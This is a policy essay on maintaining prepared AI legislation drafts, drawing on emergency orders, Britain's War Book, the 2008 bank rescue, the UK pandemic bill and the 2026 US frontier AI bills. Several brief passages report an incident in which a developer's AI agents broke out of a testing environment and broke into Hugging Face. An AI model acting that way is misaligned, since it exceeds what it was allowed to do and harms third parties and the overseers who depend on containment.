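A new efficiency estimate matters more when the threshold is based on an older model. Suppose the owner has been using a sixfold annual gain and a better study supports a tenfold one. A threshold based on a year-old model has to fall by a further factor of 1.7, which would be within the tolerance in many ledgers, but one based on the October 2023 figure has to fall by a further factor of about five.

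The owner should check the draft twice after an incident, because the first accounts are incomplete. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so an owner who checked the draft only on the first day would not have known to ask whether it covered a developer's internal evaluations.

Several of these events have predictable dates. The Supreme Court usually finishes its term by early July. Elections fall in November, and a new Congress and most state legislatures begin work in January. The full reviews therefore work well in early July and mid-December. The December review matters most in an election year like 2026, because Congress's unpassed bills die in early January, and a sponsor has to reintroduce them.

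### Emergency orders and war books

Governments have kept standby texts for much longer than AI groups. The American presidential emergency action documents are secret plans and orders that officials prepare for a president to use in an extreme emergency. They began under President Eisenhower in response to the threat of nuclear war. The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) draws on more than 500 pages about reviews by George W. Bush's staff in 2004, 2006 and 2008. Bush's presidential library withheld another 6,000 pages.

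These officials reviewed the documents about every two years and responded to at least one court ruling. According to a June 2008 memo, government lawyers were still revising one document because of a recent Supreme Court opinion. The Brennan Center infers that this was *Boumediene v. Bush*, which recognised the right of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay to challenge their detention in court. If so, the lawyers started work within weeks of the ruling. But the 2004 review began more than two years after the attacks of September 11, 2001, even though officials described it as urgent because of the terrorist threat.

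The reviewers added eight documents, for a total of 56, and seem to have withdrawn none. The Brennan Center gives the same total for 2017, up from 48 a couple of decades earlier. One of the older documents relied on a Second World War power to close or take over facilities for "wire communication." That meant telephones and telegrams at the time, but a president might now apply it to the internet. Bush's staff noticed how broad the power was, and the administration added three more documents on the same subject. As far as anyone outside knows, no president has used an emergency action document, so it's impossible to judge whether the reviews kept them usable.

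An index from the George W. Bush Presidential Library's *Binder* (2022) lists five-page drafts, each consisting of a summary, an executive order and comments. This format is worth copying for AI drafts. The summary would help a busy sponsor, and the next owner could use the comments to understand the reasons behind the text.

Britain's Government War Book set out what each department would do as war approached. The National Archives describes a standing committee, established in 1911, whose main function was to prepare it. Mason argues in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* that officials could not have designed or carried out the 1939 edition without the continuous series of editions since 1911 and existing emergency powers. This is one author's judgement about one country, but it supports giving a draft a permanent owner.

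During the Cold War, officials regularly rehearsed and updated the book, according to Forces News, but the upkeep was expensive. The work ended after the Soviet threat did, though accounts differ about the date. PoliticsHome puts the end of home defence planning in the mid-1990s. Reader.gr's *Σε πολεμική δίνη η Ευρώπη*, a Greek summary of Sky News's reporting, says the government gradually abandoned the system after the Soviet collapse and largely sidelined it in the early 2000s. A Czech report, Centrum.cz's *Londýn po 22 letech přepisuje utajené plány pro případ války*, dates the last revision to 2004. That year, a new law, the Civil Contingencies Act, shifted planning toward floods, pandemics and terrorism.

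Allison (2026) reports in *War Books to be rewritten by the end of this year* that the government now plans to rewrite the book by the end of 2026. Reader.gr adds that the work will probably expose serious gaps in staff, equipment and infrastructure. The people who stopped maintaining the book saved money every year while the threat seemed remote, but their successors now have to rewrite it in a hurry. An AI group faces the same temptation to stop updating its drafts whenever attention to AI fades.

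### The rehearsal

Mason questions the assumption that officials who had never seen the War Book could simply activate it, citing the memoirs of Ronald Wells, who joined the War Book sub-committee in 1935. Britain plans to test the new version in 2027, in a home defence exercise that UK Defence Journal's *UK to hold largest home defence exercise in decades* describes as the largest for several decades.

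An advocacy group can run a much smaller test. In one possible scenario, someone has published an open-weight model that finds and exploits software flaws without human help, and a wave of ransomware attacks has followed. A colleague who didn't write the draft gets two days to fill in the blanks, recalculate the threshold, check the agency's name and powers, and produce a clean bill with a two-page summary. A second colleague plays a sceptical legislative aide, and the draft's owner takes no part.

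The group should record how many hours the work took and how many errors the two found that weren't in the ledger. Each of those errors gets its own row. If two days aren't enough, the draft is probably too complicated to use in a crisis.

### What happened to the Center for AI Policy

CAIP published its model bill in April 2024 and a second edition in April 2025. Both editions depended heavily on Green-Lowe, whom CAIP had hired as legislative director and who remained responsible for writing and editing the bill when he became executive director. He also managed the team, hired staff and, until October 2024, wrote all the fundraising applications. CAIP had the equivalent of about six full-time employees on average.

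In 2025 he warned that CAIP would have to shut down unless it found new money within 30 days. Soon afterwards, Kraus announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, CAIP's newsletter, that a lack of funding had left the organisation "essentially closed for the foreseeable future," although new donations might still revive it. In their last normal week, the staff finished an estimate of what the bill would cost to implement.

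Green-Lowe and a former staff member give different reasons for the loss of funding, and neither blames the bill. Green-Lowe says donors told him that other groups were more cost-effective but couldn't or wouldn't explain how they had measured this. In *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, the former staff member blames both CAIP's mistakes, such as hiring too quickly, and funders who set too high a bar for advocacy.

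There is no public sign that anyone maintains the bill now. The former staff member knew of no advocacy organisation still developing legislative frameworks of this kind, and had compiled a package of internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor. An owner following the schedule above would have reviewed the 2025 edition four times by mid-December 2026.

Outdated pages on the website add to the problem. In March 2026, the page for the second edition, the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), still described staff as working with Congress and available for meetings. In May 2026, CAIP's superseded *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) was also still online, on a page that called it "our model legislation." A congressional aide who found it through a search engine could easily mistake the Act's 10^24 FLOP threshold for CAIP's current advice.

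The dates on the two pages don't help much either. The first is dated March 11, 2024, four weeks before CAIP announced the bill, and an outsider can't tell whether the text changed in between. The second is dated April 30, 2025, but links to a cost estimate, apparently the one that staff finished in CAIP's last week, so someone seems to have edited the page without changing the date. A change record would have shown whether and when each page was edited.

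Green-Lowe believes Congress might have acted on AI in spring 2023, and that the AI safety movement wasted the opportunity because it had no concrete policy or political network ready. If another opportunity came now, the policy would exist, but someone new would have to update it.

A draft is most likely to lose its owner when the organisation is small and new. In a discussion of recruitment, Green-Lowe observed that a group with six months of money has little reason to invest in better procedures, because it may not survive long enough to benefit. The same reasoning applies to maintaining drafts. CAIP had a package of documents at the end but no one to give it to. The agreement with an outside organisation should therefore be in place from the day the draft is published, while there is still someone to negotiate it.

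An older organisation with broader funding may be better able to maintain a draft. Public Citizen, a consumer group founded in 1971, publishes *Model Artificial Intelligence Legislation for State Lawmakers*. On that page, the group names a contact for legislators, tracks what other states have done, and offers help in adapting each bill. The bills may not all be current, but legislators know whom to ask.

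### When to withdraw a draft

Owners are reluctant to withdraw something that took months to write, so the rule should leave them little choice. A draft should come out of circulation if any of these things happens:

- the owner leaves and nobody takes over within 60 days;
- two full reviews in a row don't take place;
- a premise that the main duties depend on has failed, and the owner has no replacement for it;
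- a newer edition or an enacted law has taken its place.

The owner should archive a withdrawn draft rather than delete it, with the word "withdrawn" on every page. In its place, the owner posts a short notice that gives the date, the reason and a link to any newer version. A sponsor who has nothing better can still start from the archived text after a new audit.

Someone has to apply this rule, and CAIP no longer had any staff. So each edition should also have an expiry notice on its front page, such as "Last checked on July 6, 2026. Do not use after January 31, 2027 without a new check." The notice still works when the organisation is gone, and it stays on any saved copy.

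### Secrecy or publication

Few people can correct a secret draft. The Brennan Center found no evidence that Bush's staff consulted Congress about the emergency action documents, although some of the documents may have relied on powers that Congress had granted. Access to the War Book was also very limited. According to Wikipedia's *Government War Book*, fewer than 100 copies existed across the government in 1964, and the text had 16 chapters in 1966.

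A war plan has to be secret because an enemy could exploit it. The reasons for keeping an AI bill private are weaker. Secrecy gives opponents less time to organise and spares the drafters from defending details that may change. Publication brings in critics, who found real faults in CAIP's first bill, and lets another group take over the text if its owner disappears.

The new War Book will probably combine both approaches. London Loves Business' *MPs consider issuing survival handbook as Britain braces for potential large-scale war* (2026) reports that much of it will remain classified but part will be public. An AI group could likewise publish the bill, the change record and most of the ledger, but keep the runbook private because it contains phone numbers and judgements about which legislators might help. Some of that information is confidential by custom. Green-Lowe, for instance, would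 not name the congressional offices that had accepted CAIP's edits, because doing so would have seriously breached Washington norms.

The case for openness is strongest for a prepared executive order, because it takes effect without a vote. If the drafters can't publish it, they should at least show it to legislators from both parties.

### Using language models for upkeep

The memo's author would like organisations to revise their runbooks more than twice a year, but doesn't expect them to until they let language models read all their emails and texts, identify what has changed and update the runbooks continuously.

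A model doesn't need access to staff email to help maintain a draft bill, because most of the bill's ledger rows depend on public facts. Each week the model could compare every cited statute with a saved copy, look for renamed agencies and new efficiency estimates, and send the owner a list of rows that may have changed. The owner would check the list and make the edits. Reading staff email would mainly add private news, such as an aide's change of job. That news is useful for a runbook, but reading the email would also expose what congressional offices have said in confidence.

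AI can also be used to monitor other people's bills. The ACLU's *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2026) describes using AI to compare large numbers of bills with known model texts. The ACLU found that a 2024 Senate bill, the AI Civil Rights Act, was very similar to a model bill from the Lawyers' Committee. It also found markedly fewer bills resembling the Workday Model Bill in 2025 than in 2024. The owner of a shelved draft could use the same method to find out if a legislator has introduced an old version, which is when a correction is most urgent.

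Weekly checks don't replace the full reviews. A model working through the ledger can only check assumptions that somebody has written down, and a full review is partly meant to find assumptions missing from the ledger.

### One current draft or five

The hours below are invented, to show how an organisation might budget for one draft with 40 ledger rows.

| Task | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Two full reviews, 40 hours each | 80 |
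| Six early reviews, 8 hours each | 48 |
| One rehearsal: two people for two days, plus 8 hours of preparation | 40 |
| Weekly check of the news and any flagged changes | 50 |
| Total | 218 |

This is about an eighth of one person's working year, or 2% of the time of a six-person staff. If the estimate is roughly right, CAIP had enough staff time for the work. The problems were that its busiest employee had to do it and that the whole staff left at once.

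Five drafts can share the weekly check but not much else, so maintaining them takes about 890 hours a year, or half of one person's time. If the organisation has only the original 218 hours, each draft gets 34 hours a year, which isn't enough for one full review.

Whether to keep one draft current and withdraw the other four depends on how likely each draft is to be needed and how much value a neglected draft loses. Suppose each of the five drafts is written for a different crisis and only one of the crises will happen. Keeping all five without updating them guarantees a text on the right subject, but an old one. Keeping one current helps only if its crisis is the one that happens. If all five crises are equally likely, keeping the single current draft is better only if a neglected draft has lost more than four-fifths of its value. If one crisis has a 50% chance of happening, keeping the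 draft for that crisis current is better once a neglected draft has lost more than half its value.

A neglected draft with a good ledger may keep most of its value, because someone can repair it in a few days. Without a ledger, it can be worse than having no draft, since a hurried legislature may enact the old numbers. An organisation with five drafts and one part-time owner should therefore write the missing ledgers before deciding which drafts to withdraw.

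It may also be able to combine them. If the five bills use the same definitions, agency and schedule of numbers, the owner can keep those in one shared file and correct each of them once. The part about each particular danger, such as pathogens or attacks on power grids, remains separate and may have only a handful of rows.

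## How earlier prepared drafts fared when they were needed

Drafts that officials eventually used make it easier to judge how much value a draft loses while it waits. Three examples are the US Treasury's 2008 plan for a bank rescue, a British bill for an influenza pandemic, and an amendment on refrigerant gases that governments adopted in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. The first two left a detailed record of what officials kept and rewrote.

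### The American bank rescue of 2008

In summer 2006, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told his staff to prepare for a financial shock. They sketched broad responses and expected the details to depend on the crisis. Swagel (2009), who joined the department that December as assistant secretary for economic policy, describes what followed in *The Financial Crisis*. He admits that his account will inevitably look defensive.

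The planning became urgent in March 2008, when the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed. Swagel and a colleague, Neel Kashkari, wrote a memo that went through more than a dozen versions in March and April. They called it "Break the Glass," and Bank Director's *Break the Glass* describes them and Paulson sharing it with Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve. The memo listed four options:

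- buy the mortgage-related assets that were losing value on banks' books;
- insure those assets;
- buy stakes in the banks, which would add directly to their capital, the cushion that absorbs a bank's losses;
- refinance risky mortgages into loans with a government guarantee.

The plan assumed that banks were short of capital, not just cash. Swagel and Kashkari based its $500 billion fund on an estimate that American financial institutions would lose $250 billion on mortgage securities. They expected Congress to refuse such a fund until Paulson and Bernanke could testify that the financial system was close to collapse, by which time it might be too late.

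That moment came in the third week of September. Lehman Brothers failed on Monday the 15th, the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG on Tuesday, and investors were pulling money out of funds they had thought were safe. On Wednesday night Treasury staff went back over the options, which Swagel describes as familiar from the spring. On Saturday the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion.

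The amount had grown by 40% in five months, a modest error for a shelved draft. The Treasury had also dropped most of the options and asked only for power to buy mortgage-related assets. Swagel says Paulson really meant to buy assets, and that Congress would never have approved a request to buy stakes in banks. House Republicans would have seen it as nationalisation, and Democrats would not have voted for it without Republican support.

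Congress heavily rewrote the request, adding several oversight bodies, restrictions on executives' pay, and a rule against paying a bank more for an asset than the bank had paid. The House still rejected the bill on September 29, by 228 votes to 205, and stock prices fell almost 9% that day. An amended version became law on October 3.

As gabsherm argues, the three-page draft set the terms of the negotiation, since the core of the request survived. But Swagel calls its sparseness a communications mistake. One section barred any court from reviewing the Treasury's decisions, and he thinks the many layers of oversight in the final law were partly a reaction to that section. A short draft should probably include a few lines on oversight.

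### How "troubled assets" came to include shares in banks

The most important change was to the definition of "troubled assets", which has two parts in the US Congress' *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008*. The first covers mortgages and related securities issued on or before March 14, 2008, the Friday before the weekend when Bear Stearns collapsed. The second covers "any other financial instrument" whose purchase the Treasury secretary finds necessary for financial market stability. The secretary has to consult the chairman of the Federal Reserve first and send the finding to Congress in writing.

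When markets kept falling after the law passed, Paulson decided that putting capital into banks would do more good per dollar than buying mortgage securities. He didn't need to go back to Congress, because the law covered financial instruments, and new shares in a sound bank are one, though few people would describe them as a troubled asset. Staff worked out the terms between October 9 and October 13, when the heads of the nine largest American banks came to the Treasury and accepted the money. By late January the Treasury had put $194.2 billion into 317 institutions.

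Some of the preparation for this was already out of date. The staff had planned to invest alongside private investors on similar terms, but by October hardly any private investors were willing, so the staff had to write new terms in four days. The extra interest banks charged one another for one-month loans, a common measure of their distrust of each other, then fell from nearly 3.5 percentage points to about 1. The government began guaranteeing new bank debt at the same time, so the fall can't be attributed to the capital alone.

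Accounts differ on whether the original three pages would have allowed the switch. The Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act and Recent Financial Turmoil* describes them as covering only mortgage-related assets and credits the Act with adding the second definition. Swagel argues that shares in a company that issues mortgages were already mortgage-related assets. His reading is possible, but it is harder to apply to a bank that issued no mortgages, and without the second definition the Treasury would have had to defend it during a panic.

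Some of the provisions that Congress added hindered the original plan to buy mortgage assets. Congressional staff insisted that the government receive warrants, which are rights to buy shares in the bank that sold the asset. This made bids hard to compare, because two banks could offer identical securities with warrants of very different value. The Treasury had auctions nearly ready by late October, but expected them to handle only $5 billion to $10 billion a month even after a trial period. On November 12, Paulson announced that he would not use the fund to buy mortgage assets.

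### The cost to accountability

Law professors Posner and Vermeule recount in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* that critics called the Treasury's original request a "blank check." They point out that the final law gave the Treasury more power than it had asked for, and that the new oversight bodies "lacked coercive power." They don't regard this as a scandal, because they think legislators in a serious crisis have too little information and time to do anything but hand broad power to the executive.

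The rescue of the car industry shows how broadly the Act's wording could be read. The White House asked Congress for specific authority to support the carmakers and failed to get it. The Treasury then used the bank fund to support them in December 2008 and January 2009. It could do so because the Act defined a "financial institution" as "any institution, including, but not limited to," banks, insurers and similar firms. The Act required a written finding for anything unrelated to mortgages to count as a troubled asset, but it set no such condition for financial institutions, so a drafter who leaves two terms open has to limit both.

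It was also hard to tell from the Act's text what the Treasury would do. Brookings' *Making the Rescue Package Work* (October 2008) called the Act "surprisingly coy" about rebuilding banks' capital, which was reportedly one of its goals. Six months after the Act passed, a report by the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), which the Act created, was still comparing liquidation, receivership and subsidy as basic strategies. The panel's members approved the report by only three votes to two.

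Swagel has the opposite complaint, that more people would soon be overseeing the programme than running it. But he also describes one check that constrained the Treasury. Congress had split the money in half, and by November his colleagues doubted that it would release the second half. They concluded that they could not again ask for money for one purpose and spend it on another. An AI draft could copy this by letting an agency use an emergency power on a limited number of developers and requiring a new vote before the agency can use it on more.

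### The British pandemic bill

Britain had a nearly complete pandemic bill by January 21, 2020. The contents list from that date in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (2020) shows 22 clauses and 7 schedules, with the placeholder "Name to be replaced" for the minister's name. One schedule modifies a 2016 Northern Ireland law, so officials wrote or revised at least that part in 2016 or later. They had discussed some of the measures as early as 2011.

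Judging by the headings, the drafters expected an outbreak to cause more illness and deaths than the available staff could handle. The bill would have let more nurses register quickly, relaxed the rules on mental health treatment, simplified the paperwork for cremations and allowed the early release of prisoners. Only the clause on closing schools and childcare would have done much to keep people apart.

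On March 9, Hammond and Sweeney (2020) told ministers in *Covid-19*, a Cabinet Secretariat paper, that this draft had formed the basis of the new coronavirus bill. Departments had confirmed whether they could still do without the measures they had earlier rejected, and had listed what else they might need in a reasonable worst case for this particular virus. Each provision then had to be necessary to prevent significant harm and impossible to achieve without an act of Parliament.

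The question about rejected measures is easy to overlook, and it can only be answered if someone has kept a list of them. The entry on mental health, for example, mentions a 2011 proposal to let staff without the usual qualifications do the work of approved mental health staff. The audit ledger described earlier covers only what is in a draft, so it should have a second page for provisions that the drafters considered and left out, with their reasons.

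The March paper kept several subjects from the January draft, including the registration of nurses, legal cover for health workers and the easing of councils' duties to assess people's care needs. It also covered subjects that don't appear in the January headings, such as sick pay, information about passengers, and pension rules that discouraged retired staff from returning to work. These documents don't show how much of the January wording was kept.

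One addition, requested by the environment department, was a set of shelved clauses drafted for Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. They would let a minister demand information from food companies that refused to provide it voluntarily. Officials had written them for trouble at the ports, but a pandemic could disrupt food supplies too. This supports keeping such provisions in separate modules that drafters can move between texts.

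According to the Health Foundation's *Coronavirus Act 2020*, the government introduced the bill on March 19 and it became law on March 25, six days before the target in the March 9 paper. The officials had also designed it so they would not have to predict exactly which powers they would need. Ministers could switch many of the powers on and off separately, or suspend and revive them if another wave came. The whole Act was due to expire after two years.

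The bill's text was better prepared than the arrangements for carrying it out. A secret draft can be legally complete while the people who must put it into practice don't know it exists. Officials expected the clause on legal cover for health workers to take effect as soon as the bill passed. Yet on March 9 they still could not discuss the claims process with the bodies that would run it, because they needed a minister's permission to reveal the clause.

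### Where planning for influenza misled

Officials working on the bill had judged that the legal needs of a coronavirus outbreak were "not fundamentally distinct" from those of an influenza pandemic, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). This was right for much of the bill, because a hospital that has lost a fifth of its staff to illness needs retired nurses to return whichever virus caused it.

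The March paper was less accurate about the course of the outbreak. It described many of the powers as tools for managing a peak, and predicted that ministers would relax councils' care duties for only "a small number of weeks." Two weeks later the government ordered a national lockdown. In England, it imposed the lockdown, the most drastic measure of the pandemic, through regulations under a 1984 public health law rather than through the prepared bill.

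The wider planning had the same weakness. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the public inquiry's report on how ready the country had been, found that the government's 2011 pandemic strategy was outdated and untested and that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, according to a summary by the law firm Harper Macleod. The inquiry recommended a new strategy for civil emergencies in general, reassessed at least every three years.

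That criticism applies to the strategy. The bill was a separate document with a better record, but it shows that recent editing is not enough. The new version produced in January 2020 still had headings that reflected an old idea of what a pandemic would require. An AI draft could have the same fault if its owner corrected every number on schedule but never asked whether the next incident would involve a released model. Rehearsing a crisis the draft wasn't written for is probably the best way to find such a fault.

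### The hydrofluorocarbon amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons are gases that replaced ozone-damaging chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners. They do little harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate strongly. The Montreal Protocol did not cover them, so governments had to amend it.

Chatham House argues from this case that a complete draft speeds agreement once political support arrives. It also notes that governments held informal discussions alongside the official negotiations, where they could try out ideas without committing themselves. Such discussions seem a sensible way to improve a treaty draft until that support arrives, since a government can learn which clauses others will reject before anyone has to defend them in public.

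The case provides little evidence about shelved drafts. Chatham House doesn't compare the American-led draft with the text adopted at Kigali, so its account can't show how much of the draft survived. It also doesn't show how long the negotiations would have taken without a draft. No sudden crisis forced governments to act in 2016, so the case is better evidence that a text can survive a long wait than that it can be used in a hurry.

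The timetable in the adopted amendment seems to have been the hardest part to prepare. Developed countries start cutting in 2019, most developing countries freeze their consumption in 2024, and a smaller group that includes India does so in 2028. Those dates divide the burden between countries, which is one of the questions Chatham House advises drafters to postpone. One government can propose such dates in advance, but the others still have to bargain over them. A prepared AI treaty would probably meet the same difficulty over who has to limit training first.

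### Comparing the three

| | Bank rescue | Pandemic bill | Hydrofluorocarbon amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared | March and April 2008 | By January 2020, with some proposals from 2011 | Years before 2016 |
| Form | A memo listing options | A bill with clauses and schedules | A full treaty amendment |
| Main assumption | Banks lack capital, and Congress will act only near collapse | An influenza pandemic overwhelms staff and services | Governments will extend the ozone treaty to these gases |
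| Changed before use | Larger losses, and few private investors left | A different virus | More political support |
| Rewritten | Amount, oversight, and the definition of troubled assets | New powers on sick pay, pensions and other matters | Unclear |
| What allowed the rewriting | An open definition, and staff who knew the plan | Departments that knew the draft, and powers that ministers could switch on and off | Informal talks and an existing treaty |

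The bank memo was the least finished of the three texts, yet it remained useful through the largest change of plan. It set out more than one option, so when buying assets looked too slow, an alternative was already on paper. The memo could be that loose because a large department had lawyers who could write terms in four days. An advocacy group has no such department, so it is better off giving a legislator a full bill, plus a page on the alternatives it considered, than a list of options.

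In the American case, Swagel and Kashkari, who had prepared the plan, were also still at the Treasury in October 2008 to change it, and Kashkari took charge of the office that ran the programme. Nobody at the Center for AI Policy would be in that position today.

### What the cases can show about AI drafts

Three cases are too few to support a general rule, and these are among the best known because officials used the drafts. Nobody knows how many other drafts were never needed, or were so out of date that officials ignored them.

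Swagel also mentions other plans the Treasury prepared at about the same time, which allow a slightly fairer test. Staff designed a subsidy for struggling homeowners in October 2007, and the next administration adopted a refined version in March 2009. The Treasury published a blueprint for reorganising financial regulation in March 2008, but in September everyone agreed that this was the wrong moment for it. The auctions were nearly ready when Paulson cancelled them. Counting the Break the Glass memo, officials used two of the four plans within about a year and a half, both after changes. This record covers only one department in one crisis, but it is less flattering than the bank rescue alone.

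It's also hard to say how much the preparation mattered. Bankers had been urging the Treasury to buy bad assets for months, and academic economists were publicly calling for it to buy stakes in banks, so Paulson might have chosen the same two policies without the memo. The memo's most plausible benefit was saving time, since the department had already debated the options with the Federal Reserve.

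The subjects of these drafts also changed more slowly than AI does. The bank plan is a partial exception, because markets in September 2008 changed by the hour, faster than AI ever has. But the legal categories stayed the same, and a mortgage or a share meant in October what it had meant in April. The rules for registering a death change little from one decade to the next, and a kilogram of refrigerant gas warms the climate as much as it did when diplomats first proposed to restrict it. In an AI draft, both the numbers and the definitions go out of date faster. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a compute threshold will be wrong by a factor of about two after five months, which is how long the bank plan waited.

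The most important difference for a drafter is who would object to a broad definition. The Treasury could not force banks to accept capital, so it offered attractive terms, and most of the nine bank chiefs needed little persuasion. Banks that had just received cheap money had no reason to sue over the meaning of "troubled assets." The law also barred courts from issuing injunctions against the Treasury's purchases. An AI law would usually impose duties and costs, so a company covered by an open-ended phrase would have good reason to challenge it. American judges now defer less to agencies in such disputes than they did in 2008.

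An AI draft can still use the two-part definition. The first part would list the models the drafters already know they want to cover, and the second would let an agency add others after a written finding. To survive a lawsuit, the second part would have to specify what the agency may add and why, much more precisely than "any other financial instrument" does. The 2008 wording is a better model for spending provisions. A bill that funds emergency testing or pays outside experts could leave the choice of what to buy almost entirely open, because the recipients would be unlikely to complain.

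## American frontier AI drafts in 2026

The federal frontier AI drafts of 2026 show how fast a prepared text can change before a legislature adopts it. Two members of the House of Representatives released three versions of one proposal between June and November. In the same months, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. None of the drafts had become law by early December, so they can't show what happens to a text after adoption.

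### One large draft becomes a short bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4. The 269-page draft had four titles, covering frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. In a Q&A, Lori Trahan's office (2026) said the draft would "federalize" the leading state laws on frontier safety, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In return, for three years it would preempt (override) state laws on how developers build models.

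The sponsors asked for comments on the draft and received many. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two technology trade groups supported the draft, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, were among the groups that challenged its preemption clause. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought the preemption clause made it harmful on balance.

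Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced part of the draft as a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). They announced it on July 21, and two days later the House sent it to committee as H.R. 9925.

Dividing a long draft makes it easier to update, because a mistake in a workforce survey can no longer delay the safety duties. But a part can lose provisions it depended on. The June draft protected whistleblowers at AI companies and authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), nearly seven times its budget at the time. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists no whistleblower protections and no money for the official who would run the July bill's system.

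### The three versions compared

Trahan published an outline of a third version on November 19. Her office had not released the full text by November 29, so the last column of the table lists only the changes that she or the press had described.

| | June 4 draft | July bill | November 19 outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | No change reported |
| Covered developers | Basic duties above $50 million in yearly revenue, strictest duties above $500 million | Basic duties for every frontier developer, with two higher tiers based on revenue and AI spending | No change reported |
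| Internal use | Evaluation is not deployment, but incident duties apply | Safety frameworks must cover internal use, and large developers must report catastrophic risk from it | Disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models |
| Incident reporting | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Expanded |
| Audits | Every six months for large developers | Yearly for large developers, with continuing assessment of the largest | More independent verification |
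| Power to order corrections | Fines | Fines, and temporary orders against a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Officials can order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards |
| State laws | No state regulation of model development for three years | No new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting | Stricter state laws survive |
| Expiry | Transparency and audit duties end after three years unless Congress renews them | None in the official summary | No change reported |
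| Power to update definitions | Congress has to revisit the main duties after three years | An Under Secretary may raise thresholds | No change reported |
| Overseer | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | An Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department |

The compute threshold most needs recalculating, but nobody has reported any change to it. The name of the overseer has changed with every version. A drafter who built a state bill or a company's compliance plan around CAISI in June would have had to revise it twice before December.

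The July bill replaced the $500 million revenue floor with two tests. A developer is large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over the previous 36 months. A developer is very large if its revenue is above $5 billion and its spending is above $10 billion. Jay Obernolte's office described the link to spending as a way to spare smaller companies.

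These tests fix only some of the earlier faults. The imaginary laboratory that spends $1 billion a year and sells nothing had no transparency or reporting duties under the June draft. Under the July bill, it has to report critical safety incidents and, if it releases its model, publish a transparency report. But it still doesn't need a safety framework or an audit, because those duties apply only to large developers, which must meet both tests, and the laboratory has no revenue. Changing "and" to "or" between the tests would extend those duties to it.

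The delay is much shorter, though. If the laboratory started selling its model in February 2027 and earned $2 billion at a steady rate through December, it would pass $50 million in about nine days. Under the June draft, it would not have become a large developer until January 2028.

The bill text from Lori Trahan's office (2026) counts spending on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the company accounts for it. It excludes the cost of running models for customers, so a cloud company that only hosts other developers' models shouldn't reach the threshold. Because safety testing counts, a company just above $1 billion could escape the large tier by testing less. That incentive is probably weak, but excluding security and evaluation would remove it.

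The changes to incident reporting were also mixed. The official summary of the July bill omits the June draft's overly broad category, any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures. It still includes loss of control, with no requirement that anyone be injured, so the break-in at Hugging Face would probably still be reportable. However, the definition of catastrophic risk now refers to harm "in a single incident," words the June draft had left out, so damage that many copies of a model do to different companies may no longer be added together.

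Of the three texts, the July bill has the weakest protection against going out of date. The June draft had a crude protection against outdated numbers, because Congress would have had to renew the main duties after three years. The July bill has no such deadline, and its Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. No federal official could therefore extend the bill to a dangerous model trained with 10^25 FLOP, and if a state required audits of such models, federal law might override the requirement. The November outline would let the states act again, but it does not address the federal threshold.

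### A floor for state laws

The July bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the November outline replaces this clause with "floor preemption," under which federal duties are a minimum and states may set stricter ones.

The technology industry argues for uniform rules on the grounds that companies can't easily follow fifty different laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, though that figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The bill count is a weak argument for this clause, which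 concerns only closely related laws on frontier safety, such as the three examples in the official summary.

A floor still leaves companies with more than one set of rules. The outline's label also doesn't settle how to treat a state law that is stricter than the federal one in one place and weaker in another. California's SB 53 is weaker on incident reporting, allowing 15 days for most incidents where the July bill allows 72 hours. But SB 53 requires a company with $600 million in yearly revenue that spent $500 million on AI over three years to publish a safety framework, and the federal bill would not. The text therefore needs to specify whether courts should compare whole laws or single duties. Comparing single duties is easier to apply, with wording such as "A state requirement remains in force if it gives at least as much protection as the federal requirement on the same subject."

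### Which changes came from events and which from the election

The timing suggests that the Hugging Face incident had little to do with the July bill's wording. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and the official summary is dated July 21. The changes had been under way for weeks, and Representative Scott Peters, one of the first cosponsors, said they came from comments by researchers, experts and advocates. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute praised the revised bill in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, crediting the sponsors' engagement with critics for the narrower preemption clause and stronger audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was more reserved.

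In the July press release from Lori Trahan's office, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the sponsors, cited that week's breakout from a developer's testing environment as the kind of event that companies shouldn't keep secret.

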